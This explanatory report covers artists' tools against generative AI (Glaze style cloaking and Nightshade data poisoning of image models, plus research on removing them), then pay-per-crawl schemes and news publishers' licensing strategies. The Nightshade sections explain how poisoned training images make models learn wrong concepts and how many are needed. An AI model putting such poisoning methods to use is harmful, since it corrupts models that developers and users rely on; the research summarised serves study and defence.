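Text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion use a feature extractor to turn each picture into features, a list of numbers that is more compact than the pixels and captures such things as shapes, colours and brushwork. Most of the model's processing uses these features. During training, the model learns from captioned pictures which features go with which words. When a user types a prompt, the model starts from random numbers and removes the noise step by step until the features match the prompt. A decoder then turns the features into a picture.

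A model can imitate well-known artists because many captions in its training data contain their names. Imitating a less famous artist takes an extra step called fine-tuning. Somebody downloads a set of the artist's pictures, adds the artist's name to each caption and trains the finished model a little further on them. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) reports that this takes as few as 20 pictures and less than 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card. Afterwards, anyone who puts the artist's name in a prompt gets new pictures in that style. A Reddit user published a model fine-tuned this way on the work of the American illustrator Hollie Mengert.

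### How Glaze changes a picture

Suppose an artist wants to post a watercolour of a harbour. Glaze first makes a second version of the picture, with the same harbour in a very different style, such as a Van Gogh oil painting. The artist never publishes this version. Glaze uses it as a target and looks for a small change to the watercolour that gives it nearly the same features as the oil painting:

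```
minimise over δ:   Dist( Φ(x + δ), Φ(Ω(x, T)) )
subject to:        |δ| < p
```

- x is the original picture, and δ is the change to its pixels, so x + δ is the picture the artist publishes.
- T is the other style, and Ω(x, T) is the second version of the picture in that style.
- Φ is the feature extractor, and Dist is the distance between two lists of features.
- |δ| is the visible difference between the original and the published picture. Glaze measures it with LPIPS, a score designed to match people's judgement of how different two images look.
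- p is the budget, the largest visible difference allowed.

Glaze adjusts δ, the change to the picture, 500 times to reduce the sum of two terms: the squared distance between the features of the altered picture and those of the target, and a penalty for exceeding the budget p. With p at 0.05, a change that scores 0.04 on LPIPS incurs no penalty, while one that scores 0.07 incurs a penalty of 0.02 times a fixed weight. This took about seven minutes per picture on an ordinary processor.

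The second version matters because Glaze can change the picture only slightly. Earlier programs that hid faces from recognition software shifted all of a picture's features, and the team found that this did not work against image models. The watercolour and the oil painting show the same harbour, so their features differ mainly in style, and Glaze concentrates its changes on those differences. A model fine-tuned on many pictures altered this way associates the artist's name with a blend of the two styles.

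### How well Glaze did in its first tests

The team tested Glaze on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and on DALL·E-mega, a weaker model. They fine-tuned the models on work by 195 historical painters and by four living artists, who each supplied 26 to 34 unpublished pieces. They then showed professional artists imitations beside the originals and asked how well the protection had worked. The table gives the share who called it successful or very successful, with the budget at 0.05.

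| Test | Share who rated the protection successful |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, living artists, no Glaze | 4.6% |
| Stable Diffusion, living artists, with Glaze | 94.3% |
| Stable Diffusion, Glaze on only a quarter of the pictures | 87.2% |
| Scenario.gg, living artists, no Glaze | 6.2% |
| Scenario.gg, living artists, with Glaze | 92.5% |

Scenario.gg was a commercial service that fine-tuned models on pictures its customers uploaded. The team did not know which model the service used, so this test came closest to real conditions. The team also tried several ways of undoing the changes, and the protection still succeeded in at least 85 percent of ratings. But artists also counted it as a success when the imitation was simply a bad picture, so these figures do not show that the style always stayed hidden.

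Of the 1,156 artists surveyed, more than 92 percent were willing to post pictures altered this much. Nearly a third would have accepted a budget of 0.2, which makes the changes clearly visible. Many already posted their work at low resolution or with watermarks.

### How Nightshade differs

Glaze protects an artist only against people who fine-tune a model on that artist's work, and it works best when most of the pictures they use are glazed. A few hundred glazed pictures would have little effect on a new model trained on hundreds of millions. Nightshade is designed to change what such a model produces for everybody.

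Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Nightshade*, start from the observation that even a huge training set contains relatively few pictures of any one thing. In LAION-Aesthetic, a public dataset of 600 million captioned pictures, more than 92 percent of the nouns they counted each appeared with fewer than 0.04 percent of the pictures. An attacker who wants to change what a model learns "dog" means therefore has to outweigh only the pictures of dogs and closely related things.

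Nightshade's calculation is almost the same as Glaze's, but its target is a different object or style altogether. To turn "dog" into "cat", Nightshade changes a real photograph of a dog until its features match those of a generated picture of a cat. The photograph still looks like a dog and is still captioned as one, but a model trained on it learns to connect the word "dog" with cat-like features. All poisoned dog pictures should have the same wrong object as their target, so that their effects add up instead of cancelling out. Nightshade's user guide therefore asks the artist to confirm a single word for the main subject of each picture, and suggests placing that word in a caption or nearby text.

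The researchers trained one model from scratch on a million captioned pictures and updated three existing ones, including Stable Diffusion XL, with 100,000 new pictures each. They attacked 121 concepts and used an automatic classifier and 185 human raters to measure how often the models then drew the wrong thing. The attack succeeded 70 to 80 percent of the time with 50 poisoned pictures per concept, and more than 84 percent of the time with 200. Poisoning "dog" also spoiled "puppy" and "husky", so users could not avoid the fault by choosing a synonym. When the researchers poisoned 250 concepts in Stable Diffusion XL with 100 pictures each, its images got worse even for prompts they had not attacked. By their measures, the model did worse than an image generator from 2017.

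These small numbers depend on how much clean material the model is trained on along with the poison. About 0.1 percent of the pictures in LAION-Aesthetic relate to dragons, so an update with 100,000 similar pictures would include only about 100 of them. Adding 100 poisoned pictures would mean that half of the dragon pictures in that update were poisoned. For the model they trained from scratch, the researchers found that the number of poisoned pictures needed grew in proportion to the number of clean pictures related to the concept, at about 2 percent of them. If this held for a model trained on all of LAION-Aesthetic, an attacker would need about 12,500 poisoned pictures of dragons. That is a long extrapolation, but it contrasts with text, where 250 documents were enough for models of every size tested. Nightshade is therefore a greater threat to a developer that updates a model with small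 batches of new pictures than to one that trains from scratch on a full dataset.

### Restoring the style with ordinary tools

In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested Glaze and two similar programs, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. They used 18 pictures from each of ten artists, five historical and five contemporary. They processed the protected pictures in four ways, mostly with widely available tools, and then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on them. Raters compared each resulting imitation with one from a model fine-tuned on the unprotected originals, and said which looked better or matched the artist's style more closely.

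If the protection had no effect, raters would choose the imitation made from protected pictures half the time. With the best processing method, they chose it more than 40 percent of the time for the median artist, whichever protection the researchers used. Imitating contemporary artists worked as well as imitating historical ones. Even without processing, raters preferred 30 percent of the imitations made from glazed pictures, whereas the Glaze team's results implied at most 10 percent on this measure. Hönig and colleagues attribute this gap to small differences in the fine-tuning program, which the artist cannot control.

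The raters were online workers, because most of the artists the researchers approached did not want to take part in a study of the tools' weaknesses. Professional artists might have noticed flaws that these raters missed, but an illustrator's customers may miss them too, so ordinary viewers' opinions are at least as relevant to the harm.

In its reply on the Glaze website, the team accepted that the best method had a significant effect on the first version of Glaze and some effect on version 2.0. It argued that the processing also destroys detail in the original, especially in faces and textured paintings, and conceded that flat, smooth styles are more vulnerable. It released version 2.1 with stronger protection against the method. The team also compared Glaze to antivirus software and spam filters, which people find useful even though attackers sometimes get past them.

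The comparison is only partly right. An antivirus update protects the same computer from then on, but a new version of Glaze can't protect a picture that somebody has already saved. Even if the artist uploads a better-protected copy, an imitator can still use the old one. Hönig and colleagues add that artists may post more work because they trust the protection, so imperfect protection can leave them worse off than having none.

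### LightShed

A developer that wants to clean a training set must first find the altered pictures. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) shows that a program can do this. Glaze and Nightshade are free to download, so the researchers could make as many protected pictures as they liked and train a neural network to recognise what the two programs add. The network identified 99.98 percent of Nightshade pictures and flagged no clean ones. LightShed then estimates the change to each picture and removes it.

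*Nightshade* had reported much weaker detection two years earlier. The filters it tested caught less than half of the poisoned pictures and wrongly flagged 10 percent of the clean ones. Those filters looked for general warning signs, such as a caption that did not seem to fit its picture, whereas LightShed learns the mark that each protection leaves. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that these marks are more regular than the pictures underneath and so easier to detect.

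LightShed's removal may be less dependable than its detection. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need…* (Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) tested it on pictures protected with Mist. In more than 85 percent of comparisons, participants preferred images from a model trained on unprotected pictures, so LightShed had not undone the damage. The experiment had 15 participants, used pictures of cats, and did not include Nightshade. The LightShed team shares its code only on request and for research, but a large developer could build its own detector.

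### Newer models and newer protections

Pleimling and colleagues also tested whether ordinary AI image editors, which weren't designed to attack image protections, can remove them. They tested six schemes, some meant to protect pictures from misuse and others to watermark them, but not Glaze or Nightshade. The editors, which included the open model FLUX and OpenAI's GPT-4o, weakened all six, and more capable editors generally weakened them more. In the test with Mist, participants preferred GPT-4o's results to those of LightShed and of Hönig and colleagues' best method in at least 87 percent of comparisons.

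One result makes it less clear what these findings mean for artists. When asked which image better showed a cat, participants preferred the GPT-4o version to images based on the unprotected originals in more than 80 percent of comparisons. GPT-4o had evidently redrawn the pictures as well as cleaned them. Redrawing can produce a convincing cat, but it could also remove some of the brushwork that somebody imitating an illustrator wants to copy. The study did not ask artists to judge this.

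Kang, Park and colleagues examined six newer protections on 300 artworks in *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?* (November 2026), and found that the same protection at the same strength worked well for some pictures and hardly at all for others. Their program, PATINA, predicts how well each picture will resist imitation and picks a method and strength to suit it. A picture passed their main test if its protection score reached the level at which raters judged about half of the imitations to have lost the style or become unusable. On one measure of style, 17.8 percent of pictures fell below this level when all had the same setting, compared with 3.8 percent under PATINA, with the alterations equally visible on average.

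This improvement holds only if the imitator doesn't clean the pictures first. After strong cleaning, only about half of the artworks passed, even with the perturbation at full strength, and an artwork can pass even if up to half of its imitations succeed. PATINA can warn the artist beforehand which pictures are likely to fail after cleaning. Of the pictures it flagged, 33 percent passed, compared with 74 percent of the others. An artist could keep the flagged pictures offline or post them at low resolution.

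Kang and colleagues worked with versions of Stable Diffusion and leave open whether their findings apply to newer designs such as FLUX. *VOID* (2026) tests a new protection on models including FLUX.1 Kontext and FLUX.2 Klein, but computes the changes to the image on the much older Stable Diffusion 1.5. Artists always face this mismatch between models, because the program must compute the changes on a model available today, and an imitator may use one released next year.

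### Do altered images raise the cost of training?

MediaNama (2024) quotes the Nightshade team's stated goal as "to increase the cost of training on unlicensed data". The team does not promise to keep pictures out of training sets. If cleaning up a poisoned dataset cost enough, developers would prefer to pay artists for clean files. On the University of Chicago podcast Big Brains, Zhao describes this as giving copyright "a little bit of teeth".

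Detection probably costs too little for that. Suppose a detector checks 100 pictures a second on a graphics processor that rents for $2 an hour. Checking all 600 million pictures in LAION-Aesthetic would take about 1,700 hours and cost about $3,300. *Nightshade* puts the cost of training the first version of Stable Diffusion at $600,000, so the check would add about half a percent. Developers would also have to pay engineers to update the detector for new versions of Nightshade, but they can spread that cost over all their models.

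Shan and colleagues respond that if developers detect the poisoned pictures and discard them, the artists still get what they wanted, because Nightshade has worked as a "do-not-train" mark. This is a good argument for artists who only want to be left out, but it assumes that developers cannot clean the pictures and use them anyway, which LightShed's creators say they can do. It also fits badly with Nightshade's guide, which advises artists not to label poisoned pictures because developers would filter them out. Artists who want their work excluded should welcome that filtering, so secrecy helps only those who want the poison to reach the model.

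Developers can also avoid the problem by using older pictures. Datasets collected before 2023 contain no glazed or poisoned work, and they include much of what established artists had posted by then. The Glaze team acknowledges that imitators can copy these artists' styles from old pictures alone. Artists who are still building a portfolio have a better chance of protection. In the team's survey, more than 40 percent of artists with work online expected to post enough within a year for protected pictures to make up over a fifth of their online total.

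Glaze may still discourage a casual imitator who doesn't know about cleaning or won't bother with it. That was more plausible in 2023 than it is now, when ordinary image editors can do much of the cleaning. For a company training a large model, neither program has yet created a cost comparable to that of licensing pictures from thousands of artists.

### Millions of downloads, but no affected public model

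Artists had downloaded Glaze more than 740,000 times by June 2023, and Nightshade reached 250,000 downloads in its first five days. By June 2025 the two had been downloaded almost nine million times in total, according to the University of Cambridge. These figures are strong evidence that artists want a defence they can use without anyone's permission, but much weaker evidence of how much training data has been altered. One person may download several versions, and nobody has counted how many altered pictures are online or how many of them developers have collected.

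No one has shown that Glaze or Nightshade changed a base model that a company offers to the public. Nightshade's creators had themselves trained or updated the models it spoiled. Glaze worked on Scenario.gg, but only on custom models that the service built from pictures the researchers had uploaded. AI companies rarely disclose what their image models are trained on, so some damage could have gone unnoticed, but poisoning that made a model draw cats whenever any user asked for dogs would be hard to miss.

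## Charging crawlers for access

Nightshade's creators hoped to get developers to pay for pictures by making unlicensed ones more expensive to use. Web publishers can ask for payment directly. Under a pay-per-crawl scheme, the server responds to a crawler's request with a price and delivers the page once the crawler agrees to pay. Cloudflare began privately testing such a scheme in July 2025. A year later it started moving towards pay-per-use, in which an AI company pays when it uses the content in an answer.

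### One paid request

The exchange relies on status code 402, "payment required", which has been part of the web's standards for decades but hardly any site used. Cloudflare's *Introducing pay per crawl* (2025) sets out the steps. The crawler's operator first sets up billing with Cloudflare and registers the public key for its signed requests. The site owner sets the same price for every page. Suppose that price is two cents and the crawler wants /news/flood.html.

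1. The crawler sends a signed request for the page.
2. Cloudflare replies with a 402 and the line "crawler-price: USD 0.02", but no page.
3. The crawler repeats its signed request and adds "crawler-exact-price: USD 0.02" to accept.
4. Cloudflare returns the page with the line "crawler-charged: USD 0.02" and records the sale.
5. Cloudflare later adds up the operator's purchases, bills it and pays the publishers.

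A crawler can save a step by stating the most it will pay in its first request. If a page is priced at two cents and the request includes "crawler-max-price: USD 0.05", the crawler gets the page at once and pays two cents. If its maximum is one cent, it gets a 402 (Payment Required) response.

The signature stops other scrapers from running up a bill in a registered crawler's name. Payments go through Stripe, according to Cloudflare's *Introducing Pay Per Crawl (private beta)* (2025).

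### Why charging depends on blocking

Crawler operators have no reason to pay for pages they can get free. Cloudflare therefore lets site owners choose "Allow", "Charge" or "Block" for each crawler, and "Charge" works as a block on any crawler whose operator has no billing account. Instead of the page, the operator gets a reply offering it for sale. PPC Land reports that in August 2025 Cloudflare also began to let owners put their own prices and licensing instructions in that reply.

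Cloudflare applies a site's firewall and bot-blocking rules before it checks prices, so site owners can accidentally block a crawler before it receives the offer of paid access.

Scrapers that pose as human visitors avoid the charge, just as they avoid blocks. A publisher that depends on visitors from Google can't credibly charge Googlebot, because the site would drop out of Google's search results if Google declined to pay.

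Blocking also cannot force AI companies to pay for access. eMarketer's *Cloudflare marketplace lets websites charge AI bots for scraping* notes that AI companies may bypass or dispute the scheme, and that enforcement beyond Cloudflare's customers may depend on other networks offering something similar. Plagiarism Today's *Cloudflare Launches Tool to Monetize AI Crawlers* (2025) argues that AI companies should welcome the scheme because paying gives them legal access without negotiating. A company that fears being sued has a strong reason to pay for that access, but one that expects courts to let it use the pages for free has little reason to.

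### Other ways to set a price

TollBit sold access to pages before Cloudflare did. A publisher's server redirects the bots it recognises to TollBit's paywall, where they can buy pages at rates the publisher sets. TollBit has mainly signed up smaller AI companies.

RSL, short for Really Simple Licensing, is a standard for writing licence terms that software can read. A publisher adds the address of a licence file to robots.txt, and the file states which uses the publisher permits and what they cost. The publisher can charge for each crawl or for each use in an answer, or ask only for credit. RSL launched in September 2025 with backers including Reddit, Yahoo and Medium. The RSL Collective, a non-profit, offers to negotiate and collect payments for its members, much as collecting societies do for songwriters. RSL cannot stop a crawler that ignores the file, so a publisher still needs a server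 or proxy that blocks unlicensed crawlers. No leading AI developer had agreed to pay under RSL at its launch.

Microsoft started its Publisher Content Marketplace in February 2026 with publishers including the Associated Press, Condé Nast and People Inc. Publishers offer content on stated terms, and AI companies pay according to how much their products use it. The marketplace had a large buyer from the start because Microsoft's own Copilot uses the content. But Microsoft also measures usage, so publishers depend on its figures.

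The x402 protocol, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced in 2025, lets a program pay a site it has never dealt with. The site's 402 reply gives a price and where to send the money. The program signs a payment, usually in stablecoins (digital tokens that follow the value of a currency such as the dollar), and repeats its request. *Announcing the Monetization Gateway* (Lohe, 2026) explains that very small sales were pointless with older payment systems because collecting the money cost more than the sale was worth. Pay-per-crawl avoids this by adding up many purchases before it bills the crawler's operator, but the operator needs an account first.

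| Scheme | What the buyer pays for | Who enforces payment | Who has agreed to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare's Pay Per Crawl | Each page delivered | Cloudflare, by withholding the page | Cloudflare named no buyer at launch |
| TollBit | Each page delivered | The publisher's server and TollBit's paywall | Mainly smaller AI companies |
| RSL | Whatever the licence file specifies | The publisher's server or proxy | No leading developer at launch |
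| Microsoft's marketplace | Use in an AI product | Microsoft, by contract | Microsoft, for Copilot |
| x402 | Each request | The seller's server or proxy | Any program with funds, sale by sale |
| Cloudflare's Pay Per Use | Each use that the buyer reports | Cloudflare bills, but relies on the buyer's reports | Ceramic.ai and You.com joined the first experiments |

Cloudflare's Monetization Gateway uses x402 to charge for web pages, datasets and software services. Cloudflare opened a waiting list in July 2026 and a closed test on 30 September. Sellers based in the United States can apply to join the test. The sellers named in Cloudflare's *Monetization Gateway beta* (2026) include Ceramic.ai, a search company, and Stocktwits, a social network for investors. They charge for AI processing, data connections and tools. Software developers already buy these by the request, so the sales would be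 weak evidence of whether AI companies will pay for articles.

### From pay-per-crawl to pay-per-use

Conroy, in *Making AI search smarter*, calls crawling "a crude measure of value". An AI company may fetch a page once and cite it in thousands of answers, or fetch it repeatedly and never use it. Under pay-per-crawl, a newspaper that charges a tenth of a cent would earn only that amount if an assistant fetched an article once and used it in 5,000 answers. It would earn five dollars if it charged the same price for each use.

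Pay-per-crawl would also charge crawlers for revisiting unchanged pages. These revisits make up more than half of the crawling by what Cloudflare calls "good bots", a category that isn't limited to AI crawlers. Crawler operators who had to pay for each page would soon avoid these visits, so publishers would be unlikely to earn much from them.

In July 2026 Cloudflare announced experiments with two buyers that define use differently. Ceramic.ai pays a publisher whenever its content appears in Ceramic's search results. It also shows the publisher which queries led to the content, which page and excerpt appeared, and the content's average rank. You.com lets AI agents buy individual pieces of premium content as needed. According to PPC Land, Cloudflare disclosed no prices for either arrangement.

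The wider test began on 30 September. Under the terms in Cloudflare's *Pay Per Use* (2026), AI companies report when they use a publisher's content, and Cloudflare handles billing, payments and reports to publishers. *Cloudflare Moves Monetization Gateway & Pay Per Use Into Beta* (Southern, 2026) likewise describes payment for the uses "that buyers report".

This makes the publisher more dependent on the buyer's honesty. Cloudflare can count every page that passes through its network, but it can't see how often an AI company uses a stored copy. A publisher could ask an assistant questions that can be answered only from the publisher's articles and compare the results with the reported uses. That might expose a buyer that reported nothing, but not one that left out a tenth of its uses.

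### Whether leading developers pay

Ceramic.ai and You.com are much smaller than the companies whose crawlers publishers complain about most. In July 2025, Cloudflare said most leading publishers and AI companies were joining it in blocking crawlers by default unless their operators paid. But an AI company can support that default without buying access itself, and one that already has licences may want its competitors blocked.

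Cloudflare's chief executive said in November that OpenAI pays for a related service, hints that tell its crawler when pages have changed (Southern, 2026, *Cloudflare CEO Likens AI Agent Optimization To A New Version Of SEO*). The arrangement grew out of a joint project to help ChatGPT find fresh pages with fewer wasted requests. Cloudflare claimed that its signals had helped OpenAI index hundreds of millions of new pages (Southern, 2026, *ChatGPT Search Can Draw On More Pages After A Cloudflare Pilot*).

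These hints let OpenAI crawl less and make its search results more current. OpenAI's payments show that a leading developer will buy information that makes crawling more efficient, but they don't show that it will pay for pages it could otherwise fetch for free.

Southern (2026), in *Google's AI Payment Pilot Vs. Cloudflare & Microsoft Models*, compares Google's pilot for paying publishers with Cloudflare's and Microsoft's schemes and finds that they differ in how they pay, what site owners control and what they report. Google and Microsoft may therefore end up paying more publishers without ever accepting a price sent by a publisher's server, which would give them much more control over the terms than they would have under pay-per-crawl.

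### What a site could earn

The example below takes a small news site that relies on advertising and compares one month's income from pay-per-crawl with the advertising income the site might lose to Google's AI summaries.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI crawler requests a month | 200,000 | Assumed |
| Share of requests from crawlers that pay | 5% | Assumed |
| Price per page | $0.001 | Lowest price in a guide by Prebid |
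| Monthly visits from Google before AI summaries | 100,000 | Assumed |
| Share of those visits from searches that now show a summary | 30% | Assumed |
| Fall in clicks when a summary appears | 47% | Pew Research Center |
| Pages read per visit | 2 | Assumed |
| Advertising income per 1,000 pages read | $10 | Assumed |

*Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page* (Rijo, 2026) covers a guide to the ways AI companies pay publishers. The guide comes from Prebid, whose software publishers use to auction advertising space. At $0.001 a page, a site earns $10 a month if paying crawlers fetch 10,000 of its pages. Suppose the site also loses 47 percent of its 30,000 visits, or about 14,000. At two pages a visit, that costs it about $280 in advertising.

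The loss is uncertain even if the assumptions about the site are right. Pew found that people clicked an ordinary search result 8 percent of the time when Google showed a summary and 15 percent when it did not. The two groups of searches may have differed in other ways, and Google called the method flawed. PPC Land also cites two estimates from Ahrefs, which sells search marketing tools, that summaries cut clicks on the top result by 34.5 percent and, in a later analysis, 58 percent. The Ahrefs estimates would put the site's monthly loss between about $210 and $350.

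If every crawler paid, the site would earn $200. But operators would then have a reason to stop re-fetching unchanged pages, and if those re-fetches were half of the requests, the income would drop to $100. With only 5 percent paying, the site would have to charge 2.8 cents a page to make up for the lost advertising, and some of its few customers would probably leave at that price. A bigger site would earn more, but if its crawling and readership grew in proportion, the income would cover the same small share of the loss.

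The largest publishers earn more by negotiating deals than by charging per page. Rijo reports that direct deals with AI companies are worth up to $50 million a year and go mostly to the largest groups. To earn that much at a tenth of a cent a page, a publisher would have to sell 50 billion pages a year, roughly the number AI crawlers requested each day across Cloudflare's entire network in March 2025.

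Cloudflare has published little evidence of what its customers earn. In their review of the first year, Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear write that a market for content "has emerged", but they give no revenue figure for pay-per-crawl. They also concede that licensing is unlikely to fully replace the income publishers have lost, and that the value of content remains unsettled. If pay-per-crawl had brought publishers large sums, Cloudflare would have had a strong reason to report them there.

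Cloudflare is more forthcoming about the requests it blocks. Search Engine Land's *Cloudflare* reports 416 billion blocked AI bot requests from July 2025 until late that year. At a tenth of a cent each, they would have been worth $416 million, but this is not a forecast of what publishers could earn, because many of the sites had not offered to sell and many of the bots would not have bought.

### Training, substitutes and consent

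Charging per crawl suits training especially badly. A publisher that charges a tenth of a cent per article would earn $10 from a developer that crawled its archive of 10,000 articles. A price of one cent would raise that to $100. Unless other terms prevented it, the developer could then keep the copy and train one model after another on it without paying again. Charging per use does not fix this, because a model doesn't fetch an article again when it draws on what it learned in training. Developers also cannot reliably tell which articles shaped a particular answer, so they cannot report each use.

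Publishers also compete with cheaper sources. A developer may find the same facts on a site that charges nothing, or an older copy of the article in Common Crawl's archives. Disguised scraping limits what a publisher can charge. If a scraping service delivers pages for a tenth of a cent each, a developer willing to use it has little reason to pay the publisher a cent per page. Reporting that nobody else has is worth more, but often only until other sites repeat it.

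Some publishers don't want to sell at any price. An illustrator who objects to image models on principle gains nothing by choosing "Charge", because that lets developers have the pictures if they pay. If the pictures are on a hosting platform, the platform could choose "Charge" even though the illustrator would have chosen "Block".

Pay-per-crawl also gives publishers little say in what happens to a page after the sale. The payment lines in the request and reply carry a price but no conditions on use. RSL's licence file can permit search and refuse training, but the publisher has to trust the buyer to keep to the terms. Southern's November report mentions that sites may charge agents less when they explain their visits. A discount would give AI companies a financial reason to disclose why they want a page, but the site could not easily check the explanation.

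## Refusing a licence, alone or together

A publisher can negotiate a licence with an AI company instead of posting a price per page, or it can refuse to grant one. Large developers already hold copies of much of the open web, so a refusal mostly denies them what a crawler can't supply. A licence lets a developer use the articles without risking a lawsuit from that publisher. It also provides new articles as they appear, including those behind a paywall, and an archive with reliable dates and authors, without the menus and advertisements that crawlers pick up.

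In September 2026, the US Justice Department told a New York court that AI training is fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission (Constantin, 2026, *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight*). Developers may now feel less need for legal protection.

Archives also sell for less than new reporting. In The European's *AI firms are paying millions for journalism*, Casey Newton, who founded the technology newsletter Platformer, says that even a fairly large archive makes up less than one percent of any model's training data. Rob Kelly, who had logged 99 licensing deals by September 2026, finds that training is becoming a less common part of them, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). An archive can be used once to train a model, while an assistant needs new articles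 every day to keep its answers current. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) objects to charging only for this daily use, because the model that writes the answers also learned from publishers' text.

### How much a refusal is worth

A developer without a licence can either forgo the material or take it without permission, and it will pay no more for a licence than the cheaper option would cost.

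Suppose an AI company would lose $10 million a year in business without a newspaper's articles. Taking them with disguised scrapers would cost it $1 million a year, plus an average of $5 million a year from a one-in-ten annual chance of a lawsuit that costs $50 million. The newspaper can then charge up to $6 million a year. If better blocking raised the cost of scraping to $3 million, the limit would rise to $8 million. But if other newspapers cover the same stories so well that the company would lose only $500,000 without this one, the newspaper can't charge more than that, even with better blocking or a stronger legal case. The developer may still owe money for past copying, even if it never needs another article.

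British news gives some idea of how replaceable a single outlet is. The BBC, Britain's most popular news outlet, has tried to keep OpenAI's crawlers out since 2023. The think tank IPPR put news questions to four AI tools. According to its *ChatGPT draws more on GB News, Al Jazeera, and Marie Claire*, ChatGPT never used the BBC as a source but used the Guardian, which has a licence with OpenAI, in 58 percent of its answers. Google's AI Overviews used the BBC for 52.5 percent of the questions. ChatGPT could evidently answer without the BBC, though these figures do not show whether its answers were worse as a result.

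### Four publishers

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, after months of talks failed. The case had not reached trial by October 2026 (Tobitt, *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*, 2026). In a June 2026 speech, the newspaper's publisher said the case had cost it more than $20 million in two and a half years (Sulzberger, *New York Times publisher A. G. Sulzberger on why (and how)*). The Times signed its first AI licence, with Amazon, in May 2025 (Axios, *NYT reaches AI licensing deal with Amazon*, 2025). Amazon pays $20 million to $25 million a year to train models on the articles and offer summaries through Alexa, according to TheWrap's *New York Times Seals $20 Million AI Deal With Amazon*. Engadget's *The New York Times and Amazon's AI licensing deal* puts that at nearly one percent of the Times's 2024 revenue.

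The Times evidently objects to unpaid training, not to training itself. Why Amazon agreed to pay is less clear. The Times's lawsuit against OpenAI may have convinced Amazon that using the articles without a licence was risky, but Amazon also wanted news for Alexa, and the Times wasn't suing it. OpenAI still has no licence from the Times. The Brazilian newspaper Folha is a clearer example of litigation leading to a deal. It settled its suit against OpenAI by signing an agreement with the company, according to *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026).

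People Inc., the American magazine publisher formerly called Dotdash Meredith, began blocking AI crawlers through Cloudflare in early July 2025. Its chief executive, Neil Vogel, credits the blocking with prompting calls: "since then, phones started to ring", he says in Flashes & Flames' *Neil Vogel on why Google must change on AI* (2025). He said OpenAI was the only AI company really paying at the time. On 4 November he told shareholders that People Inc. had also joined Microsoft's marketplace, which pays per use, whereas OpenAI pays a lump sum, according to Digiday's *People Inc. strikes Microsoft AI licensing deal*.

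The order of events supports Vogel, but OpenAI had signed before the blocking started, and Microsoft was recruiting publishers anyway. Not all the calls have led to income. Jon Roberts, People Inc.'s chief innovation officer, sees a boom in firms offering to sell publishers' content but "not yet a boom in the money", according to Digiday's *People Inc.'s Jon Roberts on the AI licensing boom*.

Google has less reason to seek a licence. Its share of People Inc.'s traffic fell from 54 to 24 percent in two years, according to Digital Watch's *Microsoft deal signals pay-per-use path for AI access to People Inc. content*, so the company would now lose a much smaller share of its traffic by blocking Googlebot. Axios' *AI is the biggest threat to media* (2026) reports that Vogel still said in June 2026 that "we can't actually block Google".

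Reddit had the most to sell, because few other sites have years of ordinary people's conversations on almost every subject. It began charging for bulk access to its data in 2023. In February 2024 Google agreed to pay a reported $60 million a year, and OpenAI signed its own licence that May. Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025, and in October it sued Perplexity and several scraping companies, which it accuses of taking its posts from Google's search results. Tobitt reports that a judge has let the Perplexity case go ahead. Both licences came before the lawsuits, so commercial need and restricted access probably did more than litigation to bring them about. The suits now protect the price, since Google and OpenAI would have little reason to renew if their competitors could take the same posts free.

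The Economist neither licenses its journalism to companies like OpenAI nor sues them, according to Press Gazette's *Why The Economist isn't doing deals with OpenAI* (2025). One of its executives, Arnot, says in AdExchanger's *Why The Economist is an AI outlier* that publishers get little in return for licensing and cannot take their content back afterwards. She also worries that AI assistants come between a publication and its readers. There is no sign that the refusal has changed any developer's behaviour, though it may not be meant to. A magazine that depends on subscriptions can decide that a licence fee is worth less than the readers it might lose. The Economist does not reject all money from AI companies, since it took Anthropic's Claude as the launch sponsor of a video series.

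### Why publishers break ranks

Suppose three newspapers cover a country's news equally well, and an AI company needs at least one of them. If all three refuse separate deals, the company eventually buys a joint licence for $18 million a year, or $6 million per newspaper. The table shows one newspaper's yearly income under these invented prices.

| What the other two newspapers do | This one sells separately | This one refuses |
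|---|---|---|
| Both refuse | $10 million | $6 million |
| One sells, one refuses | $5 million | $2 million |
| Both sell | $2 million | $0 |

The newspaper earns more by selling, whatever the others do. If all three follow that reasoning, each earns $2 million, a third of what it would have earned if they had held out together. Each sale also makes the remaining refusals worth less, because a company that already has one good source will pay the others only for what that source lacks. Economists call this a free-rider problem, because the first seller gets a high price as a result of its competitors' refusals but bears none of the cost of refusing.

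OpenAI's deals partly fit this pattern. Madhav Chinnappa, a consultant who spent over a decade at Google, told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI appears to sign one publisher per country, usually the largest. There are exceptions, such as India, where it signed the two largest newspaper groups. Selling early may also bring less than publishers hope. Brookings reports that readers of AI answers used to click through to licensed publishers more often than to others, but that this advantage had almost disappeared by the last quarter of 2025.

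The reasoning fails for material with no substitute. If a trade journal is the only source of prices in some market, its refusal has the same effect however many newspapers sell licences. The reasoning also fails if a service needs nearly every source. Mark Lemley, a law professor, suggests in The European that this may be true of assistants that retrieve live news, in which case the last newspaper to sign could ask for the highest fee. By contrast, one illustrator's refusal has almost no effect on a developer, even if no two illustrators draw alike, because millions of other pictures are available.

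### Denmark's joint negotiation

Danish publishers have gone furthest in acting together. Their organisation, DPCMO, was founded in 2021 and represents 99 percent of the country's news industry, according to PPA's *AI firm ProRata strikes licensing agreement with publishers*. The Ministry of Culture authorised it to grant extended collective licences, which can also cover non-member publishers. Rønde (2025), who runs the organisation, writes that its mandate has included text and data mining by AI companies since May 2024.

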